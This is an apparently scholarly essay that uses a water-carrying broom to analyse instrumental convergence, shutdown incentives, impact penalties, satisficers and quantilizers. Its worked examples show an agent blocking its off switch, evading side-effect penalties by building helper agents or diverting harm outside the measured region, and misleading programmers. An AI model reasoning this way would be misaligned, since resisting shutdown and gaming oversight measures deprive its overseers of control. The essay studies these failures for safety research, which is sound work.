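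If water is free and harmless, the broom has little reason to check the cauldron before pouring. For example, if the broom starts with a 0.9 probability that the cauldron is full and has one bucket left, pouring without looking raises the probability to 0.95. If it looks with the original camera and pours only on a "not full" reading, it pours in 9.5% of cases and succeeds in half of those, which gives 0.9 + 0.0475 = 0.9475. Checking does slightly worse because the broom doesn't pour when the camera wrongly reports "full". The broom in the film, which carries water and never inspects the cauldron, is therefore following the better plan. Checking helps when the broom has to choose between remedies, such as pouring and mending a crack, or when a remedy could spoil a cauldron that is already full.

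The same distinction explains why two versions of Bostrom's best-known example differ. In the 2012 paper, an agent has the modest goal "to make 32 paperclips". After making them, it uses spare resources to test that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and corrects any mistake it finds. Each further batch of tests brings less benefit than the one before, but as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests. Bostrom's condition for this over-verification is that there is "no relevant cost to the agent", which is premise 4.

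In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make a million paperclips. He argues that a sensible Bayesian agent would never give exactly zero probability to having failed, because success is an empirical hypothesis for which it has only uncertain evidence. The agent should therefore go on making paperclips. Bostrom also imagines it building a huge computer to search for obscure ways it might have failed. John Danaher quotes the passage in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

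The 2012 agent runs tests, while the 2014 agent keeps making paperclips. Both can be right, depending on how the goal treats extra paperclips. If the goal is exactly 32, a thirty-third is a failure, so the agent has to check whether something is wrong before it acts. If the goal is at least a million, each extra one protects against a miscount, so making more may be better than counting again.

*Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, uses the example of ten paperclips and says that trying to become more certain that there are ten is always more valuable than stopping. That wording is a little misleading, because an agent with the state objective gets nothing for certainty itself. It has a reason to run a test, however accurate, only if it could fix the fault that the test might reveal.

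### Guarding the cauldron and staying switched on

If Mickey's score depends on whether the cauldron is full tomorrow morning, the broom could also score badly if water evaporates, someone kicks the cauldron over, or Mickey starts bailing when he sees the floor. A broom that could foresee these events would have a reason to guard the cauldron. It would also have a reason to stay in working order, because it can't pour or guard when it is switched off. MIRI's transcript borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot that maximises its chance of returning from the shop with milk will take the safer of two roads, even though it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the milk if it is destroyed.

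To see how strong this reason is, suppose the broom has a belief of 0.95 and time for six more buckets. Mickey may be about to switch it off, which would leave the cauldron as it is. The broom can block the switch, but that takes as long as one bucket.

- If it pours all six buckets and Mickey leaves it running, the doubt falls from 0.05 to 0.05/64, or about 0.0008.
- If it blocks the switch and pours five, the doubt falls to 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.
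- If Mickey switches it off before it pours any, the doubt stays at 0.05.

By blocking the switch, the broom gives up 0.05/64 and protects a gain of 0.05 × 63/64. Blocking is the better plan if the chance of being switched off is greater than 1 in 63, or about 1.6%. The starting doubt of 0.05 cancels out, so a broom that was already 99.9999% sure of success would have the same threshold. The loss and the gain would both be tiny, but under premise 4 the broom has nothing else to weigh them against.

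Soares therefore claims that a system good enough at modelling its surroundings would have an incentive to subvert attempts to shut it down, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere or by misleading its programmers about how safe it is. This holds only if a shutdown would actually lower the system's score and the system recognises that it would. If Mickey always topped up the cauldron himself after switching the broom off, then by the calculation above the broom would score higher by leaving the switch alone.

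Bostrom extends the point to many intelligent agents, arguing that they are likely to preserve themselves and acquire resources because doing so would help with a wide range of goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to have to what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it.

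Gallow then models an agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices become more likely than chance. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping the same desires, and towards having more choices later, but none towards survival or resources as such. This weakens the general claim, but it does not settle the case of the broom, because the broom desires Mickey's score rather than something random, and the calculation for the switch used that score and a particular situation. Gallow's objection still applies to the step from "more cameras would be useful" to "the broom will get more cameras". That step needs premise 4, because a broom that had to give up something it valued to get a camera might reasonably go without.

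### Actions that can do harm

Premise 3 looks safe as long as a bucket of water can only help. Suppose instead that each bucket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tipping the cauldron over. After one "full" reading from the camera that may be stuck, the broom's belief is 0.9944. Another bucket would halve the doubt, but it would also risk a spill:

$$0.999 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.0056}{2}\right) \approx 0.9962$$

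The bucket is still worth pouring. After two "full" readings, the broom's belief that the cauldron is full is 0.9996, and the same calculation gives a 0.9988 chance of success if it pours the bucket. Pouring would now make success less likely, so the broom does better to put the bucket down.

An action that removes a fraction $s$ of the remaining doubt $d$ about whether the cauldron is full, and has a chance $h$ of ruining a success, is worth taking roughly when $s \times d > h$. As the doubt shrinks, the action has to become safer in proportion. When the doubt is one in a billion, a bucket that spills once in a million uses is far too dangerous. Checking can also do harm. Draper and colleagues describe a sensor that detects blemishes perfectly by flash photography, but each picture drains the robot's battery and lights up the room, which might upset the rest of the plan.

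At some point, every action the broom could take may add more risk than it removes. Premise 3 would then be false, and the broom would be most likely to succeed by standing still. Drastic measures may reach this point sooner than modest ones. If the broom seized the river to secure its water supply, it would alarm the whole valley, and the chance that somebody emptied the cauldron in response could easily exceed 1 in 9,000.

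A defender of the argument can reply that the broom can reduce the risks. It can brace the cauldron before pouring, or pour with a spoon. Standing still is also risky if there is a leak or if Mickey is on his way with a pump. This reply is plausible for a broom with many options and good predictions, but it isn't a proof. Although Cromwell's rule guarantees that some doubt remains, the broom may have no safe way to reduce it. The third premise therefore depends more on the details of the situation than the first two do.

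### Brooms that cannot do much

Premise 5 determines how much damage the conclusion describes. A broom whose search covers only pouring and looking will still use all the water it can carry and may flood the workshop, but it will not guard the door or block the switch. C-BURIDAN's makers report that it could solve only very small problems. Bostrom likewise accepts that acquiring resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that lack the technology to do it easily.

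A limited agent may also be unable to tell a good plan from a slightly better one. If the broom's predictions are accurate only to within one percentage point, it cannot reliably rank 0.9996 below 0.9998. *General agents contain world models* also defines a bounded agent, whose chance of success may fall short of the optimal agent's by up to a stated failure rate. With a failure rate of 1%, a broom could stop after four buckets and still meet this standard of competence, since four buckets give a 0.994 chance of success and no plan can exceed 1.

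A broom that stops because it can't find anything better to do is scored the same way as one that floods the workshop. If Mickey later gave the stopped broom a faster processor or a better search procedure, it could start again to fill a cauldron it had left alone for weeks.

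## Costs, deadlines and penalties as limits on effort

The broom in the last section never stops, partly because its score doesn't penalize continuing. Mickey wrote the score, so he can change that. The simplest change is to subtract points for the water the broom uses.

### The price of a bucket

Suppose a full cauldron is still worth 1, but each bucket now costs the broom an amount $c$. If it starts with a doubt of 0.1 and pours $n$ buckets, its expected score is

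$$1 - \frac{0.1}{2^n} - cn$$

The $n$th bucket raises the probability of success by $0.1/2^n$ and costs $c$, so the broom should keep pouring as long as the next bucket's gain is greater than $c$. If $c = 0.001$, the sixth bucket is worth pouring because it gains about 0.0016, but the seventh would gain only about 0.0008, so the broom stops after six.

| Cost of a bucket | Buckets poured | Doubt when the broom stops |
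|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.0125 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 0.0016 |
| One millionth | 16 | 0.0000015 |
| One billionth | 26 | 0.0000000015 |

Even a tiny cost per bucket makes the broom stop. Cutting that cost by a factor of a thousand adds only ten more buckets, because each bucket halves the doubt about whether the cauldron is full, and ten halvings shrink it about a thousandfold. The broom stops when the remaining doubt is between one and two times the cost of a bucket, so Mickey's choice of cost also determines how much doubt he accepts. If he sets the cost above 0.05, the broom pours nothing and the probability that the cauldron is full stays at 0.9.

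The same rule limits checking. A plan can raise the probability of success by at most the remaining doubt, so the broom rejects any plan whose cost exceeds that doubt. With the camera that may be stuck, the doubt levelled off at about 1 in 9,000, so a further check isn't worthwhile if its cost is more than 0.00011. Bostrom's agent that keeps testing its 32 paperclips would also stop if each test had a fixed cost.

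The broom has to search through whole plans, though, and compare each plan's total gain with its total cost. If it compared gain and cost one step at a time, it would never start digging a channel from the river, because digging gains nothing until the channel is finished.

### Costs that fall on others

Suppose there is a sluice gate upstream of the workshop. Pulling its lever takes as much effort as carrying one bucket. Opening the gate releases so much water that the cauldron is almost certain to fill, but it also floods the valley.

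After six buckets, the broom doesn't add a seventh, because that would gain 0.0008 at a cost of 0.001. Pulling the lever has the same cost but gains 0.0016, so the broom pulls it. The valley's losses don't affect this choice because the score doesn't include them.

If the broom knows about the lever from the start, it uses the lever instead of buckets, because six buckets give an expected score of 0.9924 and the lever gives 0.999. The penalty on effort has made things worse here. Without it, the broom could get almost the same score by pouring for long enough, but now the harmless plan incurs the larger penalty.

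A penalty on the broom's own effort also doesn't stop it from using someone else's. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that even a human who wants to avoid unreasonable effort may, if clever enough, get lazy and build an AI to do the work. Similarly, if Mickey penalizes the broom only for its own trips to the river, it can avoid the penalty by having a second broom make them.

Some people argue that a superintelligent agent would seek resources because it could get them at little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so any claim about its costs is a claim about its desires. This is a fair objection to assuming that a hundred cameras would cost the broom little, and it applies equally to assuming that a flooded valley would cost it a lot.

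### Deadlines

Gallow also describes a goal that seems to leave no room for excess. A superintelligent agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind or hoard resources would be irrational, because it would delay the milk.

The example works until the milk arrives. The agent is then nearly certain it has delivered the milk, but it might have gone to the wrong house or picked up cream. If it did, you are still waiting, and the sooner the agent finds out, the better. "As soon as possible" makes the agent hurry but sets no time after which further work is useless. An agent with no other goal therefore has the same reason to keep checking as Bostrom's paperclip maker.

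A fixed time frame removes most of the reason to keep checking. If the task is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, checking cannot change the result once the ten minutes are up.

But a deadline does much less to limit effort before it arrives. Suppose it is noon, the broom can pour one bucket a minute, and Mickey wants the cauldron full by 1 p.m. If pouring has no cost, the broom pours all 60 buckets, because each one raises the probability of success. The doubt falls to about 1 in 10 billion billion, and the workshop still floods. With a cost of 0.001 per bucket and no lever to pull, the broom would stop at 12:06.

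A short deadline can even make drastic plans more attractive. Ignoring the cost of effort, if the rush of water from the sluice has a 0.001 chance of smashing the cauldron, a broom with time for seven buckets does better without the lever, because its doubt afterwards is only 0.0008. With time for only six, its doubt would be 0.0016, so it pulls the lever. Gallow's agent might likewise have reason to drive through red lights, though Gallow offers the errand only as a goal that gives no reason to gather power.

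Two smaller problems remain after the deadline. First, every plan now has the same score, so the broom's next action depends on how the program breaks ties, as with the broom that rounds its beliefs. Second, the broom learns the time from a clock, which is a sensor that can err. Suppose the broom has poured six buckets and assigns a one in a million chance to the clock being fast. One more bucket is then worth 0.0008 times one millionth, which is less than a billionth but more than zero. A cost of one millionth per bucket would outweigh this a thousand times over and would also break the ties in favour of doing nothing. A deadline is therefore safer with a cost than alone.

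### Competing goals

People don't spend the whole night checking that the front door is locked, partly because they also want to sleep. Having several goals may not limit a machine's effort on each one in the same way.

Suppose Mickey gives the broom three cauldrons to fill by 1 p.m. instead of one. It can pour 20 buckets into each, which leaves a doubt of about 1 in 10 million per cauldron. Extra goals of this kind divide the broom's effort without reducing it, so the broom carries as much water as before. To reduce the total, Mickey would have to add a goal that carrying water interferes with, such as keeping the floor dry.

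The philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection on goals of the second sort. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024), like Gallow, distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it would pursue. He adds that arguments for catastrophe need an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks the theorems he examines support at most weaker claims. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, however useful the money, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

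The broom lacks such restraint only because its score contains a single item. Thorstad is therefore challenging the assumption that real machines would resemble the broom, not the reasoning about the broom itself. He makes the same objection to a model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. In the model, an agent divides its resources among regions of the universe. If it is indifferent to a region, it strips that region whenever this helps elsewhere. If its concern for the region is at most $c$, it still strips the region when the gain elsewhere is greater than $c$. Thorstad replies that the designers choose each region's weight and could give a large one to the region where people live.

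The broom's case supports him to some extent. Its score can never exceed 1 and it starts at 0.9, so no plan can gain it more than 0.1. If Mickey made a dry valley worth 0.2, the broom would never pull a lever that it knew would flood the valley. Even 0.01 would be enough, because pulling the lever scores only 0.0066 more than using the buckets. An agent that wanted as many full cauldrons as possible might always find a gain large enough to outweigh the valley. Limiting the goal therefore makes it possible to restrain the agent with a small penalty.

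Thorstad also suggests that an agent could multiply the value of each act by the probability that people would not judge it morally catastrophic. If the broom is sure that nobody minds the buckets, a 0.7% chance that people would call the flood a catastrophe is enough to make it prefer the buckets. All this works only if Mickey has thought of the valley, or the broom can predict what people would think of flooding it.

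### Tomorrow's cauldron

A repeated task might discourage extreme measures even in an agent with no scruples. A machine that has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year could seize the world's resources to recount this year's batch. But after thousands of counts, a miscount is very unlikely, and it is much more likely that people would fight back against the seizure and end next year's production.

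The size of this effect is easy to work out for a broom that has to fill the cauldron every day for a year and scores a point each time. On the first day, it has poured six buckets and has a doubt of 0.0016. It considers a measure that would remove today's doubt but has a probability $q$ of ending the whole arrangement. The measure gains 0.0016 and risks the 364 points still to come, so it is worth taking only if

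$$q < \frac{0.0016}{364}$$

That is about 1 in 230,000. If the broom had only today's cauldron to fill, and the same mishap would ruin that job, it would accept a risk of up to 1 in 640.

Gallow gives some reason to think extreme measures would rarely be so safe. He argues that a plan to eliminate humanity might leave more to chance than the alternatives, because its outcome could depend on people's responses, which are hard to predict.

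But the calculation assumes that the measure helps only today, as a recount does. Taking over the river might remove the same doubt on all 365 days. The gain is 365 × 0.0016 points and the possible loss is about 365 points, so the number of days cancels out and the broom will again accept a risk of 1 in 640. Repetition therefore makes the broom more careful only about measures that help for a single day.

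It also gives the broom a much stronger reason to stay switched on. In the earlier example, a broom with one cauldron blocked its off switch if the chance of being switched off was above 1 in 63. Blocking the switch left it with one bucket's worth of extra doubt, about 0.0008. If being switched off would also mean losing 364 future points, the threshold falls to about 1 in 470,000. This assumes that blocking the switch provokes nobody and that nobody else would fill the cauldron if the broom were off. The threat of human resistance depends on the balance of strength between the machine and the people around it, so it weakens as the machine becomes more capable, and a designer can't build it into the goal.

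### Penalties for side effects

Mickey may not think of the valley, and he certainly won't think of everything. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world, one that doesn't require a list of things to protect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from two examples. A robot that crosses a room should walk around a vase instead of breaking it, but a robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs. Forbidding all irreversible acts would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

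$$\text{reward} - \beta \times d(s; s')$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world after the agent acts, and $s'$ is a baseline, such as the state if the agent had done nothing. The deviation $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

One possible measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. The trouble is that any irreversible act then receives the maximum penalty, so that after breaking one vase an agent may as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead. Let $R(x; y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, which in the simplest version is its best chance of ever getting there. For a world with $|S|$ possible states, the measure is

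$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\; 0\big)$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all states. Suppose the broom's model includes ten conditions that the valley could be in. If the broom does nothing, it could still bring about any of them. If it opens the sluice, the flood washes away some houses, and the four conditions that include those houses can no longer be reached, so the deviation is 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the lever's score drops from 0.999 to 0.979, even though nobody told the broom that houses matter. The broom goes back to its six buckets, which incur no extra penalty because it can always empty the cauldron again.

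Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure something broader. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each auxiliary goal $i$, let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the best total score the agent could still achieve on that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

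$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \big|$$

The method then rescales this penalty, multiplies it by $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues usually used 30 in their tests, which took place in small grid worlds, and found that five were enough to prevent the side effect in one task. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. A flood in the valley, for example, would interfere with almost anything anyone might do there.

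The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its operators keeps the ability to pursue its auxiliary goals that it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. A penalty on gains gives the broom a reason to leave its switch alone and do without the extra cameras.

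The size of this penalty depends on how it is calculated. One version of the method failed the test with an off switch because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting a single step. After one step the agent could still disable the switch, so waiting barely reduced its abilities. With the experiments' settings, the penalty was 1 instead of about 250. Turner and colleagues propose comparing the effects over several steps. The weight $\lambda$ also matters. In their tests, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers and adjust the weight during use, raising it after each harmful outcome.

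### How a maximiser gets around a penalty

The choice of baseline can itself create bad incentives. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this, but it gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot hadn't acted. If the measure counts a full cauldron as a change, a broom with a 1 p.m. deadline would empty the cauldron at 1:01. Arbital's *Low impact* gives the larger-scale example of an AI that cures cancer and then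 acts to keep the annual number of deaths where it was.

Krakovna and colleagues, like Turner and colleagues, therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for each change, at the time it acts, and gains nothing by reversing the change later. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided the known bad incentives in their grid worlds, though they don't claim to have found all such incentives. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) objects that doing nothing is not always safe. If a broom has left a tap running, doing nothing leads to a flood, and Mickey would want the broom to undo its action by closing the tap.

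*Low impact agency* (2023) notes that both measures concern what *the agent* can do, so the agent can also get around a penalty for gaining ability by building a second agent, because the new ability belongs to the helper. This doesn't work against a penalty for losing ability, but it weakens the part of attainable utility preservation that was supposed to protect the off switch.

The broom will never choose a plan with a penalty of more than 0.1, because doing nothing scores 0.9 with no penalty and no plan can score above 1. But this limits only the measured penalty, and the actual damage may be much larger. Suppose the ten conditions in the broom's model describe its own valley and leave out the next valley. To avoid the penalty, the broom can open a second gate below the workshop, which diverts the flood over the hill into the next valley before it reaches any houses in the first. This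 lowers the score by another 0.001, but the measured deviation is zero, so the plan scores 0.998, which is higher than the score for carrying buckets.

A maximiser is especially likely to find a harmful plan that the measure misses, because it searches for the best score and such a plan scores very well. Arbital's page on low impact gives two more examples. Because weather is chaotic, almost any action eventually moves every atom in the atmosphere, so an AI that can't avoid moving them might as well put them wherever best serves its goal. An AI might also alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had never acted. The page adds that a maximiser will try to drive its measured impact as close to zero as it can, and that this search through strange extremes would tend to break a measure with even a subtle flaw. An agent that stopped once its impact was fairly low would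 be less likely to break the measure.

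## Accepting a 95 per cent chance of success

Costs, deadlines and penalties change the broom's score, but the broom still tries to get the highest score it can. Mickey could instead tell it what result is good enough. In *The AI Does Not Hate You*, Chivers mentions such a patch, which awards the point if the broom is 95% sure that the cauldron is full. When he asked Yudkowsky about it, Yudkowsky said he knew of no predictable failure.

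Yudkowsky also warned that a job stays limited only if the whole design is limited, including the parts below the goal that Mickey writes. His example was a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces something, such as an image, and another looks for faults in it. The two compete with no limit on effort, so a machine with a modest goal could still contain a competition that uses all the resources it can get.

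Readers who later discussed the passage online were more doubtful about the patch. One took Yudkowsky to mean only that he hadn't thought of a flaw yet, and expected him to find one within minutes or hours, much as a cryptographer expects to break an amateur's cipher. This is only a prediction. The discussion also produced some counterexamples, but whether they work depends on how Mickey writes the patch.

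### What "95% sure" could mean

Mickey could turn the patch into at least three programs:

- With an *exact target*, the broom picks the plan that brings its probability of success closest to 0.95.
- With a *belief score*, the threshold score from the discussion of belief objectives, the broom maximises its chance of ending up at least 95% sure.
- With an *acceptance rule*, any plan with a probability of success of at least 0.95 will do. The broom carries out one such plan and stops.

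A target of exactly 95% leads to odd behaviour. One bucket raises the broom's belief that the cauldron is full from 90% to 95%, and the broom must then keep it there. Looking at the cauldron would move the belief to 99.7% or 0%, so the broom covers the camera. If it has already looked and is 99.4% sure, it can return to 95% by building a device that tips the cauldron over with a probability of about 4.5%, and then not checking the result. In one online reply, someone imagined an AI that does this with a quantum coin and destroys everything around the cauldron so that nothing can disturb the figure. The person who had asked about the patch answered that the target was meant to be 95% *or more*.

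The belief score is closest to Chivers's wording, but it again gives the broom a reason to avoid bad news and seek certainty. If there is even a 1% chance that Mickey will come in and report a leak, the broom scores higher by locking him out.

Under the acceptance rule, the broom no longer ranks plans by their probability of success, so it has no reason to prefer a longer plan with a 0.9999 chance to a shorter one with a 0.95 chance. The planning program C-BURIDAN used such a rule in 1994. Mickey should not also require the probability to stay at or above 0.95 afterwards, because the broom could guarantee that by blinding itself or switching itself off.

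Arbital accepts that a rule of this kind describes a task and permits *mild optimisation*, its name for the behaviour Mickey wants. A mild optimiser told to paint one car pink paints it and stops, without trying to make tiny improvements to its chance of success. But the rule doesn't require mildness, because a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also meets the 95% threshold, however much damage it does.

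For example, suppose the broom can pour up to 50 buckets, and can also pull the sluice lever that floods the valley. Fifty acceptable plans use only buckets, and 51 use the lever. If the broom picks an acceptable plan at random, it floods the valley about half the time. Trying short plans first hardly helps, because "pour one bucket" and "pull the lever" are each one step long. The rule's safety therefore depends on how the broom chooses among acceptable plans, which the rule does not specify.

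The rule also gives no guidance when every plan falls short. If the river is dry and nothing can raise the probability of success above 90%, the broom would reject every plan, even a harmless action that raised the chance from 50% to 55%. Mickey could add "otherwise, do the best you can", but the broom would then be a maximiser whenever the job is hard. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning agent with a different fallback. When no action meets its set level, the agent explores actions it has rarely tried, and once it finds one that meets the level, it keeps to that action.

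### Does a satisficer stay a satisficer?

The same paper traces the word *satisficing* to Simon, who used it for behaviour organised around a level to be reached instead of an optimum. A broom with the acceptance rule is a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that such an agent may not remain one if it can change its own program. For any utility function $U$,

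$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So if a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its target, it can also reach the target by rewriting itself as a maximiser. This is the easier option when the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous.

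The title overstates this argument. Becoming a maximiser is acceptable under the broom's rule, but so is pouring one bucket, and the rule doesn't rank one above the other. Several commenters replied that an agent already sure of reaching its target has no need to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would certainly meet the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. A contestant on a game show wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. She tosses a coin and gets 8 if she loses. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns that down, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser before the toss, she would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2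 = 9.

But she needs the rewrite only because she chooses one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would pick "refuse the 9" and leave her program alone. Armstrong concluded from this that such a satisficer behaves like a maximiser anyway. Another commenter pointed out that this is true only when a single strategy reaches the target. When several do, the agent can still choose among them by its old rule. The broom usually has several such strategies, since one bucket is enough.

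Other replies put the limit inside the utility function. An agent that accepts any plan with at least 9 *expected* paperclips will accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected number is 10, though it will almost certainly get none. If paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing to the score, this gamble is worth almost nothing. Armstrong answered that an agent with a capped score is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. Mickey's broom already had a bounded utility function, since a full cauldron never scores more than 1.

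The argument is more worrying when the satisficer builds another agent. A broom that cannot alter its own program might still make a second broom that maximises, and the second would keep working after the first had stopped. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer will accept building another satisficer but may accept building a maximiser just as readily. Both versions of the argument assume that the agent can write such a program and that its search reaches that plan before, or as easily as, a plan to fill the cauldron with a bucket.

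Mickey could also set an upper limit. One commenter proposed a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This score gives the agent a reason not to become a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the range. In 2017 Armstrong returned to agents that are bounded from above as well as below. For the broom, an acceptable range of 0.95 to 0.97 allows one bucket but not two, which would give 0.975.

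This works for the simple rewrite but leaves a loophole, because the limit applies to an average. The broom could build a maximiser that starts up with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. If the chance of a full cauldron is about 1 when the maximiser starts and 0.9 when it doesn't, the overall probability is about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, which is within the range.

### Satisficers and power

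Turner, one of the inventors of attainable utility preservation, has a different argument, which requires no rewriting. He published it for satisficers in 2021, and he and Tadepalli gave a more general version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three possible endings: the player is caught by a ghost, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple.

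There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A maximiser goes to the ghost in the two orders where the ghost scores 10, and survives in the other four. A satisficer that picks at random among endings scoring at least 5 is certain to survive in the two orders where the ghost scores 0. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. Averaged over all six orders, its chance of survival is 2/3, the same as the maximiser's. Accepting a lower score makes no difference because the agent survives in two of the three endings.

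The general result covers any *retargetable* way of choosing, which roughly means that changing the scores can change the choice. An agent that always walked into the ghost, whatever the scores, would not be retargetable. "Power" here means keeping many outcomes within reach, as Pac-Man does by staying alive.

The theorem counts score functions and treats all the ways of shuffling a score among the outcomes as equally relevant. Mickey does not pick his score at random, so the theorem cannot be used to predict what his particular broom will do. Turner and Tadepalli themselves label the further step to real agents that take power from humanity as speculation. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises his objection about the degree of power-seeking against the 2021 theorem behind this work. His objection leaves the counting argument intact, and that argument refutes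 the simple hope that a lower target by itself makes an agent give up its options.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

The acceptance rule treated all 101 plans alike, although hardly anyone asked to fill a cauldron would open a sluice gate. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, used such differences in likelihood in a design called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The system's designer supplies a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks from it at random in proportion to $\gamma$.

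Call the fraction it keeps $T$. The quantilizer takes an action $a$ in $T$ with probability $\gamma(a)/q$ and never takes any other. Let $c(a) \geq 0$ be the harm that the action does, including harm that nobody thought of. The quantilizer's expected harm is

$$\sum_{a \in T} \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\, c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_{a} \gamma(a)\, c(a)$$

The right-hand side is the expected harm of the base distribution, divided by $q$. The inequality holds because extending the sum from $T$ to all actions can only add harm.

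If the broom chooses among the plans of 10,000 apprentices, one of whom would open the sluice, then with $q = 0.1$ it keeps the 1,000 plans most likely to fill the cauldron. The sluice plan is certainly among them, and a maximiser would pick it every time, but the broom picks it only once in 1,000 times.

| Fraction kept ($q$) | Expected harm rises at most | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not at all | 1 in 10,000 |
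| 0.1 | 10 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | certain |

At $q = 1$ the broom imitates an apprentice, and at 0.0001 it is a maximiser. The guarantee holds even if Mickey doesn't know about the valley or measure side effects, which is its main advantage over a penalty. Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected utility without raising some action's probability by more than a factor of $1/q$. The way to get the most utility under that cap is to give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is quantilizing.

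The proof needs $c(a)$ to be non-negative. *When to use quantilization* stresses this assumption, which means that the utility function leaves out only harms. Suppose 9,000 apprentices also tidy the workshop, which is worth 1 to Mickey, while the other 1,000 do damage worth 9. The hidden effects average zero. If those 1,000 also have the best plans for filling the cauldron, a broom with $q = 0.1$ always picks one of their plans and does damage worth 9, even though the bound, ten times the average, would be zero.

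A quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficer to hand its work to a maximiser. If only one apprentice in 10,000 would build a maximiser, a broom with $q = 0.1$ does so at most 1 time in 1,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. The bound does keep a rare act fairly rare, but it gives little protection if people often write helper programs.

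### Where quantilizers fail

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one apprentice in 20 would flood the workshop, the guarantee for $q = 0.1$ allows a flood up to half the time. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a model that generates descriptions of what a good person would do. The quantilizer would draw several samples from it and return the best. This approximation has a similar guarantee, because the chance that a given plan appears among ten samples is at most ten times its chance of appearing in one.

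Repeated use weakens the protection. At 1 chance in 1,000 a day, the broom has about a 31% chance of flooding the valley at least once in a year, compared with 3.6% for the apprentices. The risk is greater if the broom quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Suppose a flood requires four steps, and an apprentice takes each with probability 0.1 for innocent reasons, so that one in 10,000 takes all four. If each step looks best at the time, a broom with $q = 0.1$ takes all four and is certain to cause a flood. Ranking whole plans at once would avoid this, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the length of the job.

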